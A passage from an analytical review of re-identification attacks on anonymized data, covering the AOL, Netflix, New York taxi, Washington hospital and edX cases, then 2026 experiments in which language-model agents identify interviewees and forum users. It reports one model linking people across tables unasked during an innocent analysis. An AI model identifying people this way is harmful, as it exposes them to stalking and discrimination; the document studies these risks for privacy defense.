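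El Emam also objected that the study called its results re-identification although it had identified nobody. He argued that a bank would be unlikely to publish such a file, and that contracts and security would reduce the risk if it shared the data privately. He added that the bank had done little more than remove names, and that better techniques could have brought the risk down to an acceptable level. Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2015) took up this last point in *Supplementary Materials for How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, which supported a separate comment that *Science* published in 2016.

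Rubinstein and Hartzog cite de Montjoye and Pentland's reply, together with *No silver bullet*, for the formalists' view that attempts to measure how well de-identification works assume artificially limited attackers. This view is an objection to the risk-based method more than a defence of the 90 percent figure.

El Emam was right to object to the wording of the study's abstract, which says that four points are enough to "uniquely reidentify" 90 percent of people. The study had shown only that they were unique in the file. His point about sampling is correct when the person searching the data is a stranger, but it applies much less to a friend who has seen which bank's card someone carries. It also implies that uniqueness should fall sharply as a dataset grows to cover a whole country, which researchers could test.

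### What happens in larger datasets

El Emam estimated that four points would single out only about 1 percent of people in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this reasoning by measuring uniqueness in samples of increasing size from three months of phone records covering a million people. With three known points, the share of people who were unique fell from 98 percent among 100,000 people to 93 percent among a million. With four points, it was still 98 percent among all million people.

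They then applied El Emam's method to a case where they knew the answer. In a sample of 200,000 people, two points singled out 86 percent. The method assumes that everyone who is not unique in the full dataset has exactly one double. A sample of one person in five misses that double 80 percent of the time, so if x is the share of people who are unique in the full million,

0.86 = x + 0.8 × (1 − x).

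This method gives 30 percent, but the researchers measured about 70 percent. The result is too low because many people who are not unique match several others, and a sample is much less likely to miss all of those matches than to miss a single one. Farzanehfar and colleagues proved that the method always gives the lowest figure consistent with the sample, so El Emam had treated a lower bound as an estimate.

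Using a statistical model of how people move and use their phones, they estimated 93 percent uniqueness for four points in a dataset larger than their own, with 60 million people. They also proved that, if people's traces are independent, each added person reduces uniqueness by less than the one before. Extending the measured decline as a straight line therefore gives a lower bound of 73 percent for 20 million people and 22 percent for 60 million.

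The lower bounds are more reliable than the model's estimates. Under the model, four points would single out about 99 percent of 20 million people, slightly more than the 98 percent measured among one million, although adding people cannot make those already included more distinctive. When the researchers varied the model's assumptions, the estimate for 20 million ranged from 43 to 100 percent.

With two points, the same variations gave results between 7 and 70 percent, with an average of 31 percent. A large dataset may therefore give substantial protection against someone who knows only two random facts. With four points, even the lowest result is far above El Emam's 1 percent.

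Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and de Montjoye addressed the sampling objection for demographic data in 2019. They trained a statistical model on a sample to capture how common each attribute was and which attributes occurred together. They then used the model to estimate the chance that a person who matched a record was the right one, taking the whole population into account. They concluded that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98 percent of Americans in any dataset.

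That figure applies to an attacker who knows all 15 attributes correctly. The estimate is much lower with fewer details. ExpressVPN's *Anonymized demographic data can still be used to identify you* describes the researchers' online calculator, which estimates a 54 percent chance of identifying a man born on 12 November 1990 and living in ZIP code 02139 from those three details.

In 2025 the same three researchers published a scaling law for identification techniques, including some that use machine learning. They fit a two-parameter model to a technique's results on a small population, then use it to predict what share of people the technique would identify correctly in a much larger one. Such predictions are useful because a technique that works on a few thousand people may fail on millions, and few researchers can test it on a whole country.

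An attacker's knowledge can also go out of date. *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage* followed 3.5 million people in 33 countries for a year and found that the set of apps each person used changed slowly from month to month. Someone who knew which apps a friend used last winter might not find the same combination in this summer's data. That knowledge would still be useful against a published file of last winter's data, because the file does not change.

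### What a custodian can conclude

If four points single out 95 percent of the people in a phone dataset, a man who knows four of the recorded places and times for his former wife can almost certainly find her record. He can then see where else she has been, perhaps a clinic or a new partner's home. The 95 percent figure doesn't measure how many former husbands know this much or would use it. If one person in 1,000 had an acquaintance who knew enough and tried, fewer than one in 1,000 would be identified this way, even though four points single out 95 percent of people.

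Farzanehfar and colleagues compare their lower bound of 22 percent with the 5 percent re-identification risk that a United Nations data centre accepts, but they overlook that the 22 percent applies to an attacker who already has four correct points. A risk estimate also has to account for whether anyone has them. Narayanan and Felten made this distinction in 2014, when they wrote that the share of people who can be re-identified "is not an inherent property" but depends on the data available to a particular attacker.

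A file can be unsafe even if few or no records in it are unique. If each person's record matches exactly one other person's, an attacker who guesses between the two will be right half the time.

Uniqueness is still useful for judging a permanent release, because it shows what would happen if attackers learned more. If four ordinary facts single out nearly everyone in a file, the file is safe only while outsiders lack those facts.

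## Attacks on published datasets, and reviews that count them

Uniqueness studies don't show whether anyone can get the outside facts needed to identify the person in a record. Researchers and journalists have identified people in several real datasets, though usually only a few at a time.

### AOL's search logs

In 2006 AOL posted three months of its users' web searches on its research website, where anyone could download them. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006) gives the total as 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 accounts. AOL had replaced each user's screen name with a number but left the search text unchanged.

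*AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (2006) quotes a *New York Times* article in which reporters traced the user of account 4417749. The user had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, house sales in a particular subdivision, and several people called Arnold. This led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers. The reporters did not need to know anything about her beforehand.

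Arnold often looked up her friends' illnesses. An insurer or employer who identified her could easily have assumed the illnesses were her own, so correctly identifying someone can still lead to false conclusions about them.

### Netflix's film ratings

The same year, Netflix published 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers, about one in eight of its customers, for its recommendation contest. It removed names but kept the date of each rating. Netflix said that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably identify them in the data, because it had released only a sample and had altered some of it.

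Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested that assurance with a program that works like this:

1. It takes a few ratings and approximate dates that an attacker knows for one person, and scores every record by how well it fits them.
2. It gives more weight to obscure films, because fewer subscribers have rated them.
3. It accepts the best record only if its score is well ahead of the second best, by more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores. Otherwise it reports that the person is not in the data.

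They first gave the program facts taken from the dataset itself. Eight ratings, with dates off by up to 14 days, were enough to single out 99 percent of records, even if two of the ratings were wrong. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68 percent. Like uniqueness figures, these percentages assume that the attacker has the facts, but they also allow for errors in those facts.

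To find named people, they next collected the public ratings of a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people often review films under their own names. Rubinstein and Hartzog put the number of users at about fifty. The program matched two of them. The best record was ahead of the runner-up by 28 standard deviations in one case and 15 in the other, while for nearly all the other users the gap was 2 or less. Narayanan and Shmatikov could not confirm the matches, but gaps that large are hard to explain as coincidence. One of the matched records included ratings of political, religious and gay-themed films that the user had not made public on IMDb.

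They also asked acquaintances for their Netflix histories and found two of these people in the data. Netflix had changed at most 1 of 306 ratings for one and 5 of 229 for the other, so these changes gave almost no protection.

### New York's taxi trips

Vijay Pandurangan, a software engineer, reversed the codes in New York's taxi file. The city had put each driver's licence number and cab number through a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a fixed code and is very hard to run backwards. But the numbers follow known patterns that allow only about 22 million possibilities. Pandurangan computed the code for each one in under two minutes, then looked up the codes in the file. Using about ten computers, he restored the numbers for every trip within an hour. Public lists gave the drivers' names, so anyone could have worked out a driver's income.

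El Emam and Arbuckle, like Castro, blamed the city's poor method, which did not add a secret value to each number before hashing it. This is a good answer as far as the drivers are concerned. Pandurangan himself suggested replacing each number with a random one, and thought passengers would be harder to target because New York was so crowded.

Anthony Tockar, a data analyst, then targeted some passengers. *Anyone Interested in Data Anonymization or Differential Privacy Should Read This* (2014) quotes Tockar's account of picking out the trips that began outside a strip club between midnight and six in the morning and mapping where they ended. Drop-offs that clustered closely together suggested a frequent customer. According to mathbabe's *De-anonymizing what used to be anonymous* (2014), Tockar found out where one man lived and obtained his picture, and also traced rides by the actors Bradley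 Cooper and Jessica Alba.

Narayanan and Felten had warned that better codes would not be enough, and the search around the club indeed used only places and times. Its results are less certain than Pandurangan's, because a cluster of late-night trips from a club to one address could also be made by someone who works at the club, and a passenger dropped off outside a block of flats could be any of its residents.

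### Washington's hospital records

Washington State sold a file of all its hospital stays for $50. The 2011 file had 648,384 records. The records omitted names but included each patient's five-digit ZIP code, age in months, hospital, diagnoses, month of discharge and length of stay. Such state collections are exempt from HIPAA, and this one was more detailed than HIPAA's standard rule allows.

Sweeney (2013), in *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data*, looked for patients whom newspapers had mentioned:

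1. She searched the state's newspapers for reports of people taken to hospital in 2011. The reports identified 90 people by name or street address, and 81 of them had gone to hospitals in Washington.
2. She used an online public-records service to find their birth dates and ZIP codes.
3. She looked for hospital records with the same sex, age, ZIP code, hospital, month of admission and type of injury, as far as she knew them.
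4. She accepted a match only if exactly one record fitted. If none did, she tried again without one or two of the details.

Of the 81 people, 35 (43 percent) matched exactly one record, 21 matched two or more, and 25 matched none. A journalist reached eight of the 35, and all eight matches were correct. That is good evidence, but the sample is small. If only 70 percent of the matches had been right, there would still have been a 6 percent chance that all eight were correct.

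Ten of the 35 records mentioned something potentially sensitive, such as a venereal disease, drug dependency or a payment problem. Most of these patients had been in the news because of a road accident.

The 43 percent is a share of people in the news, not of all Washington's patients, and accident victims are unusually easy to find. Only 5,232 of the records were for motor-vehicle accidents, so an attacker who knows that someone was in such an accident can rule out more than 99 percent of the file. A neighbour who knows only that somebody had pneumonia would have more records to choose from. But Sweeney points out that employers and lenders often learn the same things newspapers report, for example when somebody asks for sick leave or explains a late payment. For a person whose accident other people know about, 43 percent is a reasonable estimate of the risk of being identified by someone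 who searches the file for them.

Washington later changed its policy to give different users different levels of access, as Chief Healthcare Executive's *Latanya Sweeney Fights for Data Privacy, One State at a Time* reports. Sweeney hopes published attacks will improve data protection as they improved encryption, where each broken scheme led to a stronger one.

### The review of fourteen attacks

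Defenders of de-identification reply that these custodians had de-identified their data poorly. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) examined the evidence for this reply in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*. They screened about 1,500 articles published by October 2010, excluded genetic data, and kept only articles in which somebody had actually identified people. This left 14 attacks, including those on AOL, Netflix and Governor Weld's hospital record.

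The average success rate was 26 percent overall and 34 percent for health data. Only two of the 14 attacks targeted data that met an existing standard. One was the HIPAA test on about 15,000 patients. In the other, researchers matched a sample of British census records with a household survey, and the national statistics office confirmed eight matches. According to the review, it is unclear what share of the census records these matches represent. The claim that attacks on properly treated data rarely succeed therefore depends on a single measured rate, the 0.013 percent from the HIPAA test.

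The 26 percent average is even less informative because it gives almost equal weight to the eleven studies that reported the number of records. An expert witness who identified 18 of 20 cancer patients for a court case counts about as much as researchers who identified 2,400 people out of 4.4 million. Across all the records in the eleven studies, attackers identified only about 0.2 percent. The review also uses different kinds of denominators. It lists the Netflix attack as 2 out of 50, the number of IMDb users tested, but the AOL attack as 1 out of 657,000, although the reporters had not tried to identify everyone in the file.

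El Emam and colleagues recognised many of these problems. Their average had an uncertainty range of 5 to 48 percent, and they concluded that the evidence was "insufficient to draw conclusions about the efficacy of de-identification methods". Yet in 2014 El Emam and Arbuckle cited this review as evidence that good practice ensures a very small risk. The review's conclusion is sounder. In *Correction* (2015), the journal added the review's missing disclosure of El Emam's company.

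The reply that the attacked datasets were badly treated is still partly right, because an attack on a weakly protected file reveals little about how a stronger method would have performed. But El Emam and colleagues judged proper treatment by HIPAA's rules, which were written for health records. El Emam and colleagues observe that Netflix's dates alone would have broken the standard rule. Removing the dates would not have solved the problem, because an attacker who knew six of eight less popular films that a subscriber had rated could still single out that subscriber in 84 percent of cases.

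### What the published record leaves out

Researchers tend to choose data that looks easy to attack, and attempts that identify nobody are less interesting to publish. Both tendencies raise the average success rate in published studies. El Emam and colleagues calculated that 23 unpublished studies with a 10 percent success rate would have been enough to bring the average significantly below 26 percent.

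Barth-Jones, in *Ethical Concerns, Conduct and Public Policy for Re-Identification and De-identification Practice*, objects to researchers who pick the most exposed groups to get more impressive results. He argues that universities reward publications but do little for a researcher who quietly helps a custodian fix a problem. He wants researchers to estimate the average risk for the whole population whenever they can. That average would help a legislator decide on a general rule, but it would be less useful to a custodian who needs to know which patients to protect, and he acknowledges that elderly people and ethnic minorities can be at greater risk.

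Malicious attackers keep their successes secret, which biases the record in the other direction. El Emam and colleagues mention an unconfirmed story about a banker who used loan applications to identify patients in a cancer registry. Custodians also have reasons to keep quiet. After the *New York Times* found Arnold, AOL's chief technology officer left and the company dismissed the person responsible for the release.

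Barth-Jones points out that very few verified re-identifications, if any, are known to have harmed someone, especially outside academic demonstrations. Sweeney likewise found no reported privacy violations involving the state hospital databases. But most patients don't know that these databases exist, and it is unclear where they would report a violation. If an employer rejected a job applicant because of a hospital record, the applicant would probably never find out. The lack of reported victims is therefore weak evidence of safety, but it doesn't suggest that secret attacks are common.

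Researchers carried out 11 of the 14 attacks in the review. Journalists, who like the researchers had a reason to publish, carried out two of the others. One was the AOL investigation. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* describes the other, in which a Canadian broadcaster obtained a government database of suspected drug reactions and matched one record with the obituary of a 26-year-old woman. The broadcaster contacted her family and used her death in a report on the drug's dangers.

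Researchers also hold back in ways that criminals would not. Narayanan and Shmatikov kept their IMDb sample small to comply with the website's terms of use. In a 2009 study that Barth-Jones praises, the geneticist Jane Gitschier inferred likely surnames for people in Utah who had given DNA for research, but decided not to check or publish them because the donors had not consented. Such limits partly explain why researchers have identified so few people.

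### An attack on data that experts had treated

The review's search ended too early to include the attacks on New York's and Washington's data. Those attacks would not have answered the review's main objection, because neither dataset met HIPAA's standard. Aloni Cohen answered that objection in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (2022), using a dataset from edX, the online-course platform of Harvard and MIT.

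The two universities wanted to publish their students' records while complying with the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the American law that governs such records. Their lawyers guided the work, and Harvard professors with expertise in privacy and statistics oversaw it. The team chose k-anonymity with k = 5 and judged re-identification unlikely. The published file covered 476,532 students and 16 courses.

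The team had applied k-anonymity to several sets of details separately. One set was the list of courses a student had taken. Each of the others covered a single course and contained the student's sex, year of birth, country, enrolment and number of forum posts. A student could have the same list of courses as four other people and, in each course, the same details as four others, yet be the only person with that full combination. When Cohen combined the sets, 33,925 students were unique. Many records had blanks, which might hide another match, but 9,125 students, or 1.9 percent, were still unique even if every blank could stand for any value.

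Cohen then took the position of an employer who reads a job applicant's online profile. People often list their edX certificates on LinkedIn, but not the courses they gave up on. Cohen selected 135 students who could be clearly singled out by their certificates and at most one other detail. Using a one-month, $119.95 LinkedIn subscription, Cohen searched for people who listed exactly the same certificates and whose other details were consistent. The search identified three students, each of whom had failed to complete at least one course.

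Cohen reports roughly 90 to 95 percent confidence in these matches. The university's ethics board had told Cohen not to contact the students, so nobody confirmed the matches. After Cohen reported the first match, Harvard and MIT replaced the file with a heavily redacted version.

The team that de-identified this dataset made two mistakes, which a defender of de-identification could cite to argue that this dataset, too, was badly treated. The team left certificates out of its quasi-identifiers while edX was working with LinkedIn to let students display them. It also deleted some rows after making the course lists k-anonymous, which left 245 students with a unique list. But the team was qualified, followed official guidance and documented its work. If "properly de-identified" excludes any dataset in which somebody later finds a mistake, a custodian cannot know before publication whether a dataset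 qualifies.

Cohen's attack therefore disproves the claim that nobody had ever succeeded against expert de-identification in a regulated setting, though it doesn't show that such de-identification usually fails. Three probable matches among 135 particularly exposed students is a low rate, compatible with the risk-based view that careful treatment leaves a small share of people at risk.

### Recovering what the custodian hid

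Cohen also attacked k-anonymity in theory. Its defenders could answer many earlier criticisms by treating every column as a quasi-identifier, which leaves an attacker no other column to exploit. Even then, Cohen's "downcoding" attack can recover some of the detail that a custodian removed by making the data less precise, without using outside facts about any individual.

Suppose a hospital wants every record to match at least one other, and hides a value only when it has to. It publishes two identical records that read "over 65, smoking status hidden". If both patients smoked, or if neither did, the hospital could have published their smoking status and the records would still have matched. Because the hospital hides as little as possible, a reader can infer that exactly one of them smokes.

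Cohen proved that this weakness can be severe. His result covers methods that generalise values by fixed categories and never remove more detail than necessary. For some kinds of data, any such method lets an attacker make at least three-eighths of the details more precise in a sizeable share of the records. The attacker needs to know the data's general distribution, but nothing about particular people.

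The theorem shows that k-anonymity gives no general guarantee, even if the custodian makes no assumptions about which columns attackers know. It doesn't show how often real files are vulnerable. Cohen constructed the data used in the proofs, had not tried the attack on the output of real de-identification software, and knew of no available package that guarantees to remove as little detail as possible. Recovering a hidden value also doesn't reveal the person's name.

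### "Two out of 480,189"

Cavoukian and Castro said that the Netflix attack had re-identified only two of 480,189 users, or 0.0004 percent. Narayanan and Felten called this a misrepresentation, because Narayanan and Shmatikov had described their result as a proof of concept that implied nothing about percentages. Narayanan and Felten argued that if somebody made a video showing how to defeat a car's security system, it would be wrong to dismiss the danger because only one car in a million had been compromised.

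The same calculation makes every attack look negligible:

| Attack | People found | People the attacker looked for | Share of those people | Share of the whole file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 1 | Unknown | Unknown | 0.0002 percent |
| Netflix, using IMDb | 2 | About 50 | 4 percent | 0.0004 percent |
| Washington State | 35 | 81 | 43 percent | 0.005 percent |
| edX, using LinkedIn | 3 | 135 | 2 percent | 0.0006 percent |

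The last column counts as failures all the people the attacker never looked for, including the 480,187 Netflix subscribers whom Narayanan and Shmatikov did not try to identify. The 4 percent, two matches among fifty IMDb users, is not a sound estimate of the risk either, because Netflix had published the records of only one customer in eight. Even if all fifty had been customers, only about six would have been in the file. Two matches out of six would be a high success rate, but nobody knows how many of the fifty were in the file.

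El Emam and Arbuckle's point about hacking, that one success does not expose everyone, is a fair reply to anyone who generalises from Thelma Arnold, since other AOL users may never have searched for their own town or surname. It is much less persuasive for Netflix, because Narayanan and Shmatikov also tested their program on records throughout the dataset and found that it worked on nearly all of them when the attacker knew eight ratings. They could not measure how many subscribers had a colleague or a public profile that would supply those ratings.

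One confirmed match disproves an assurance that nobody can be identified. To estimate how many people are at risk, a custodian also needs to know how many records the method works on and how many attackers could get the necessary facts. A failed attack by a competent team also leaves the risk uncertain, because somebody with better information might still succeed on the same file.

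## Experiments in which language models identify people from text

Netflix's ratings and edX's course records were tables, so a program could compare them column by column with details from elsewhere. Interview transcripts, forum posts and chat logs are free text, so to identify someone from them, a human reader had to guess details such as the person's job or town from passing remarks, then search for people who matched. Large language models can now do all of this. In 2026, several teams tested how well agents identify people. An agent, in this research, is a model that can run web searches and choose each one based on earlier results.

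### Why text used to be expensive

Few people would have spent as much time on a stranger as the reporters who traced Thelma Arnold through AOL's search logs. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, argue that the effort required protected most people who write online under a pseudonym. An attacker needed either neatly structured data or a skilled investigator, and investigators were worth paying only for important targets.

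British guidance recommends testing anonymised data with a "motivated intruder" who has no specialised knowledge. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* describes such a test on a report of a medical trial. The investigators still needed some expertise, since they had to know where to find public clinical information and how to make freedom-of-information requests.

In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), an agent compiled dossiers on volunteers from public sources. The volunteers estimated that a typical dossier would have taken a person 30 hours. On questions about family, relationships and location, agents did as well as professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. The volunteers were named from the start, so the study measures how cheaply an attacker can gather auxiliary information, which is only part of re-identification.

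### The interviews that Anthropic published

On 4 December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which professionals, 125 of them scientists, told an AI interviewer how they used AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. But the interviewer had asked the scientists to describe a recent project, and such a description can lead a reader to a published paper that names its authors.

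Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work. An agent searched for matching publications and rated its confidence in each. It found a match with the highest rating for seven interviews. Li compared these matches with the transcripts by hand and accepted six. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Some of the six publications were theses, which have one author, whereas a paper with several authors only narrows the search to a team.

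In the seventh case, the project was probably still under review at a journal or conference, and the agent had found earlier papers by an overlapping group of authors. Once the new paper appears, someone may be able to complete the match even though the transcript has not changed.

Two other teams tried to identify people from the same group of scientists. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, also identified six. Lermen and colleagues' agent named 11 people from 33 interviews, but the team rejected two matches because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile, which left nine. Nobody knows how far the three sets overlap, and none of the teams reports asking the scientists whether the matches were right.

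Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. Their first pass gave 124 high-confidence candidates, about 10 percent of the total, but half of these were not people at all:

| Result | Interviews |
|---|---|
| High-confidence candidate in the first pass | 124 |
| The candidate was a named person | 61 |
| The candidate was Anthropic's dataset itself | 60 |
| The candidate was a business or other organisation | 3 |
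| Match that held up when repeated | 43 |

Wen and Li ran the search up to four times for each named person and kept a match only if the same name came up at least three times. They also repeated the 60 searches that had led back to the dataset, and 11 of them produced a name this time. The final 43 matches, including one from a second search method, account for 3.4 percent of the interviews.

Even these 43 identifications are unconfirmed. Repetition removes names that came up by chance, but an agent that confuses an interviewee with a better-known colleague may do so every time. Checking the names against the transcript, which eliminated two of Lermen and colleagues' 11, can catch some of those errors. More than 43 people could also be at risk, because a stronger model might identify some of the others.

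Li told Anthropic about the first matches within a day of the release. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had told participants from the general workforce that their answers "won't be personally attributed" to them. Some scientists had criticised colleagues, and others had described uses of AI that an employer or journal might forbid.

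Anthropic's answer means that these results provide little evidence about expert de-identification. A defender of the risk-based approach can object, as with the AOL logs, that the publisher made little effort to de-identify the data.

### Online accounts with known owners

Lermen and colleagues tested whether a language-model agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. These users had linked their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers could check the agent's answers. They removed names, links and usernames from a summary of each user's posts and had the agent search the web for the author. It named 226 people correctly (67 percent) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4. On the discussion site Reddit, the agent identified 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice.

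Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts to their real names are probably easier to identify than people who want to stay hidden, but they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be much the same for other accounts. Even if that is right, the agent's precision, the share of its identifications that are correct, would be lower for those accounts. In the Hacker News test, precision was 90 percent. If the agent correctly identified ordinary users a tenth as often, it would name about 23 of 338 correctly and still name 25 wrongly, so more than half of its identifications would be wrong.

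Larger tests matched one set of profiles with another. The program searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for matches to 987 LinkedIn profiles and found 45 percent of the right accounts at 99 percent precision, though another analysis in the same paper gives 33 percent. A version of the method used to identify people in Netflix's data found 0.1 percent.

Lermen and colleagues also split the posts of individual Reddit users into two profiles, as if each person had two accounts. When they divided users' comments into an earlier and a later period, at least a year apart, the program matched about a third at 99 percent precision. It did much worse when it had to match posts in a general film forum with posts in specialised ones:

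| Films mentioned in both profiles | Users matched at 90 percent precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 percent |
| 2 to 4 | 8.4 percent |
| 5 to 9 | 23.2 percent |
| 10 or more | 48.1 percent |

Nearly half the users had only one film in common between their profiles, so the overall figure was 8.5 percent.

In all these matching tests, everyone the program looked for was among the candidates. A real attacker often can't know that. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their program would still find 9 percent of matchable people at 90 percent precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. To do that, it could falsely match no more than about one in a million people who have no match. They tested 5,000 such people, far too few to establish so low a rate. Even if the program made no mistakes on those 5,000, its true rate of false matches could plausibly be as high as 3 in 5,000, and then about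 98 percent of its matches would be wrong.

### Invented interviews about real people

To have known answers to check against, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews using public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, then removed names and other direct identifiers. Human judges could not tell these interviews from Anthropic's real ones. Wen and Li tried 15 combinations of model and settings, and the best five each identified 47 to 48 percent of the people. An attempt counted as successful if any of the names the agent offered was right.

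The agents' confidence ratings helped distinguish correct names from wrong ones. For six of the strongest combinations, 18 to 45 percent of all the names were correct, compared with 89 to 97 percent of those rated "high" or "very high". An attacker could therefore use the ratings to discard most of the errors without checking each name by hand.

Differences between the samples probably explain much of the gap between 48 percent here and 3.4 percent for Anthropic's interviews. Wen and Li chose people who publicise themselves and have web pages about their work, and they warn against applying the percentage to the general population. Occupation also mattered, since the average combination identified 51 percent of the professors but 6 percent of the actors, who share their film credits with the rest of the cast, when only confident answers are counted.

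With web access turned off, three of the models still identified 15 to 28 percent of the people from what they had learned in training. *Frontier models need only one text* (Iyyer 2026) found a stronger effect for researchers. Without searching, a model identified who wrote 55 percent of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, although the reviews had never been public. Accuracy depended on how much of a reviewer's other writing the model had seen in training. The result is therefore alarming for people who publish a lot, but it provides little evidence about the risk to patients or bank customers who have hardly written anything online.

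### What cheap attacks do to risk estimates

Some risk estimates explicitly include the attacker's effort. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* models an attacker who finds several people who might fit a Canadian report of a death, then tries to verify the matches. If the attacker checks only one match, publishing the month and year of the report but not the day keeps the risk low. If the attacker checks them all, the risk exceeds the usual 20 percent threshold no matter how vague the other details are, unless fewer than one in five matches can be verified.

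AI agents make the second kind of attacker more plausible. They can read obituaries and compare dates for a few dollars, though they may be unable to settle a case that requires talking to the family. A custodian who assumed that attackers would give up after one attempt should now recalculate the risk.

Easier attacks do not change the calculation for public data, where Ontario's method already treats an attack as certain. For data shared privately, the method assumes a probability of attack that depends partly on the attacker's skill and motivation. Low skill is now a poor reason to assume a low probability, because Li also succeeded by typing requests into ordinary consumer services. Motivation still matters, since most recipients have no wish to identify anyone.

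An agent may connect records that its user never meant to connect. Ko and colleagues gave models pairs of invented tables, one with identities and one without, in which exactly one person appeared in both. When they asked an innocent question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, one model still pointed out the shared person in 77 percent of cases and another did so in 13 percent. Each table had only ten records, which made the match easy to find. But a contract that forbids researchers to identify anyone offers less protection if their software may do it unasked. Instructing the models to respect privacy reduced the two rates to 7 percent and zero, but made answers to the original question slightly worse.

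None of these experiments tested an attack on a table that experts had de-identified. If eleven patients' records are identical, an agent cannot tell them apart any better than a person can. An agent could help identify patients by collecting facts that the custodian assumed nobody would know, but only if those facts are online. In 2011, Narayanan found that few patients had posted about their care.

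Even text revealed too little about many people to identify them. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations, chosen because they touched on private matters, from a group of at most 12 users. The agent identified one person, and the researchers could confirm the match because they knew the group's members.

### Old data and new models

Narayanan, Huey and Felten predicted that data which seems safe at release would become easier to attack. Anthropic's interviews are weak evidence for this, because Li identified people in them almost immediately after their release. AOL's search logs are a better test. Ko and colleagues selected 40 search histories with repeated references to the same places, jobs or interests, and excluded people who had searched for their own names. An agent proposed identities, and the researchers found public evidence to support ten of them.

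The logs had been public for nearly twenty years, but journalists and researchers had reported only a few identifications. A patient reporter might have identified some of the ten in 2006, so the agents may have contributed labour more than new insight, though the effect on the people in the logs is the same.

Wen and Li made a more direct comparison possible by giving the same texts to models of different ages. On 143 of the invented interviews, with names and other listed identifiers masked, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 27 percent of the people. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 79 percent at its highest setting. Both percentages are inflated because Wen and Li chose interviews that at least one model had already solved. GPT-4.1 Mini was also a small model even when it was new. Still, a custodian who tested the masked interviews only against the older model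 would have badly underestimated what attackers could do about a year later.

### Rewriting text before release

If masking names is not enough, a custodian can have a language model rewrite the text. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested this on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an agent had already traced to a person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. They processed each interview in several ways and had three models try to re-identify the interviewees from the results. To measure how useful the processed text remained, they listed 4,758 pairs of facts, one about an interviewee's background and one about what that person said, and checked how many pairs a reader could still recover.

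| Treatment | Re-identified, out of 53 | Combinations kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and other listed identifiers | 26 to 40 | 96 percent |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 97 percent |
| One rewrite with brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87 percent |
| Repeated rewriting to hide eight traits, such as age and job | 10 to 12 | 66 percent |
| Li and colleagues' method | 0 to 7 | 72 to 76 percent |
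| Random word replacement, epsilon of 140 per word | 4 to 10 | 59 percent |
| Random word replacement, epsilon of 10 per word | 0 | 0 percent |

Li and colleagues' method uses an agent to look for unusual details that could lead to the interviewee, then replaces only the risky passages. It shows that careful treatment can stop most of these attacks, as supporters of the risk-based approach would expect. But researchers lose about a quarter of the combinations, and the evidence of safety is that three current models failed in the attacks. Li and colleagues call privacy protection "difficult to make future-proof" and recommend telling participants about the remaining risk.

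The last two rows use a form of differential privacy that replaces words at random. Its guarantee applies to each word, so for a 1,000-word interview an epsilon of 10 per word could add up to 10,000, which guarantees nothing in practice. The attacks failed because the random replacements had destroyed the text.

A custodian could also replace true details with plausible false ones. When Wen and Li did this to their 143 interviews, the average share of people identified fell from 75 to 34 percent. Some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. The method also leaves researchers with false details, which may be worse for them than missing ones.

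How much usefulness text loses when it is anonymized depends on what it is for. *Tau-Eval* (2025) compared methods across several tasks and found none that was best for all of them. The largest loss, 42 percent, was in detecting hate speech, probably because the model that rewrote the text had been trained not to repeat offensive language.

Model developers could instead try to stop their models from identifying people. An instruction to protect privacy reduced the average success rate in Wen and Li's test to 22 percent, a lower rate than any change to the text produced. But attackers who run a downloadable model on their own computers can leave the instruction out. And in 37 percent of the cases where a model given the instruction did not name anyone, the right name had already appeared in its search results, where anyone with access to the search record could read it.

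## Machine-learning inference that identifies no record

Most of the attacks described so far attach a name to a record or a text. An insurer may not need to find a customer's record to judge whether the customer is ill, because other people's records can make the answer likely enough. In computer science, attribute inference means learning a fact about a person from data without necessarily finding that person's record. Narayanan and colleagues treat it as a form of re-identification and cite it as one reason removing names is not enough.

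### Two ways to learn that Alice is ill

In Narayanan and colleagues' example, an analyst has narrowed Alice's medical record down to one of ten records without names, nine of which show liver cancer. Without other information, the chance that she has the disease is 90 percent.

Now suppose Alice has never been a patient at the hospital. A company uses the hospital's nameless records to train a model that estimates the chance of liver disease from a person's age, sex, job and prescriptions. The company enters Alice's details, and the model gives a figure of 60 percent.

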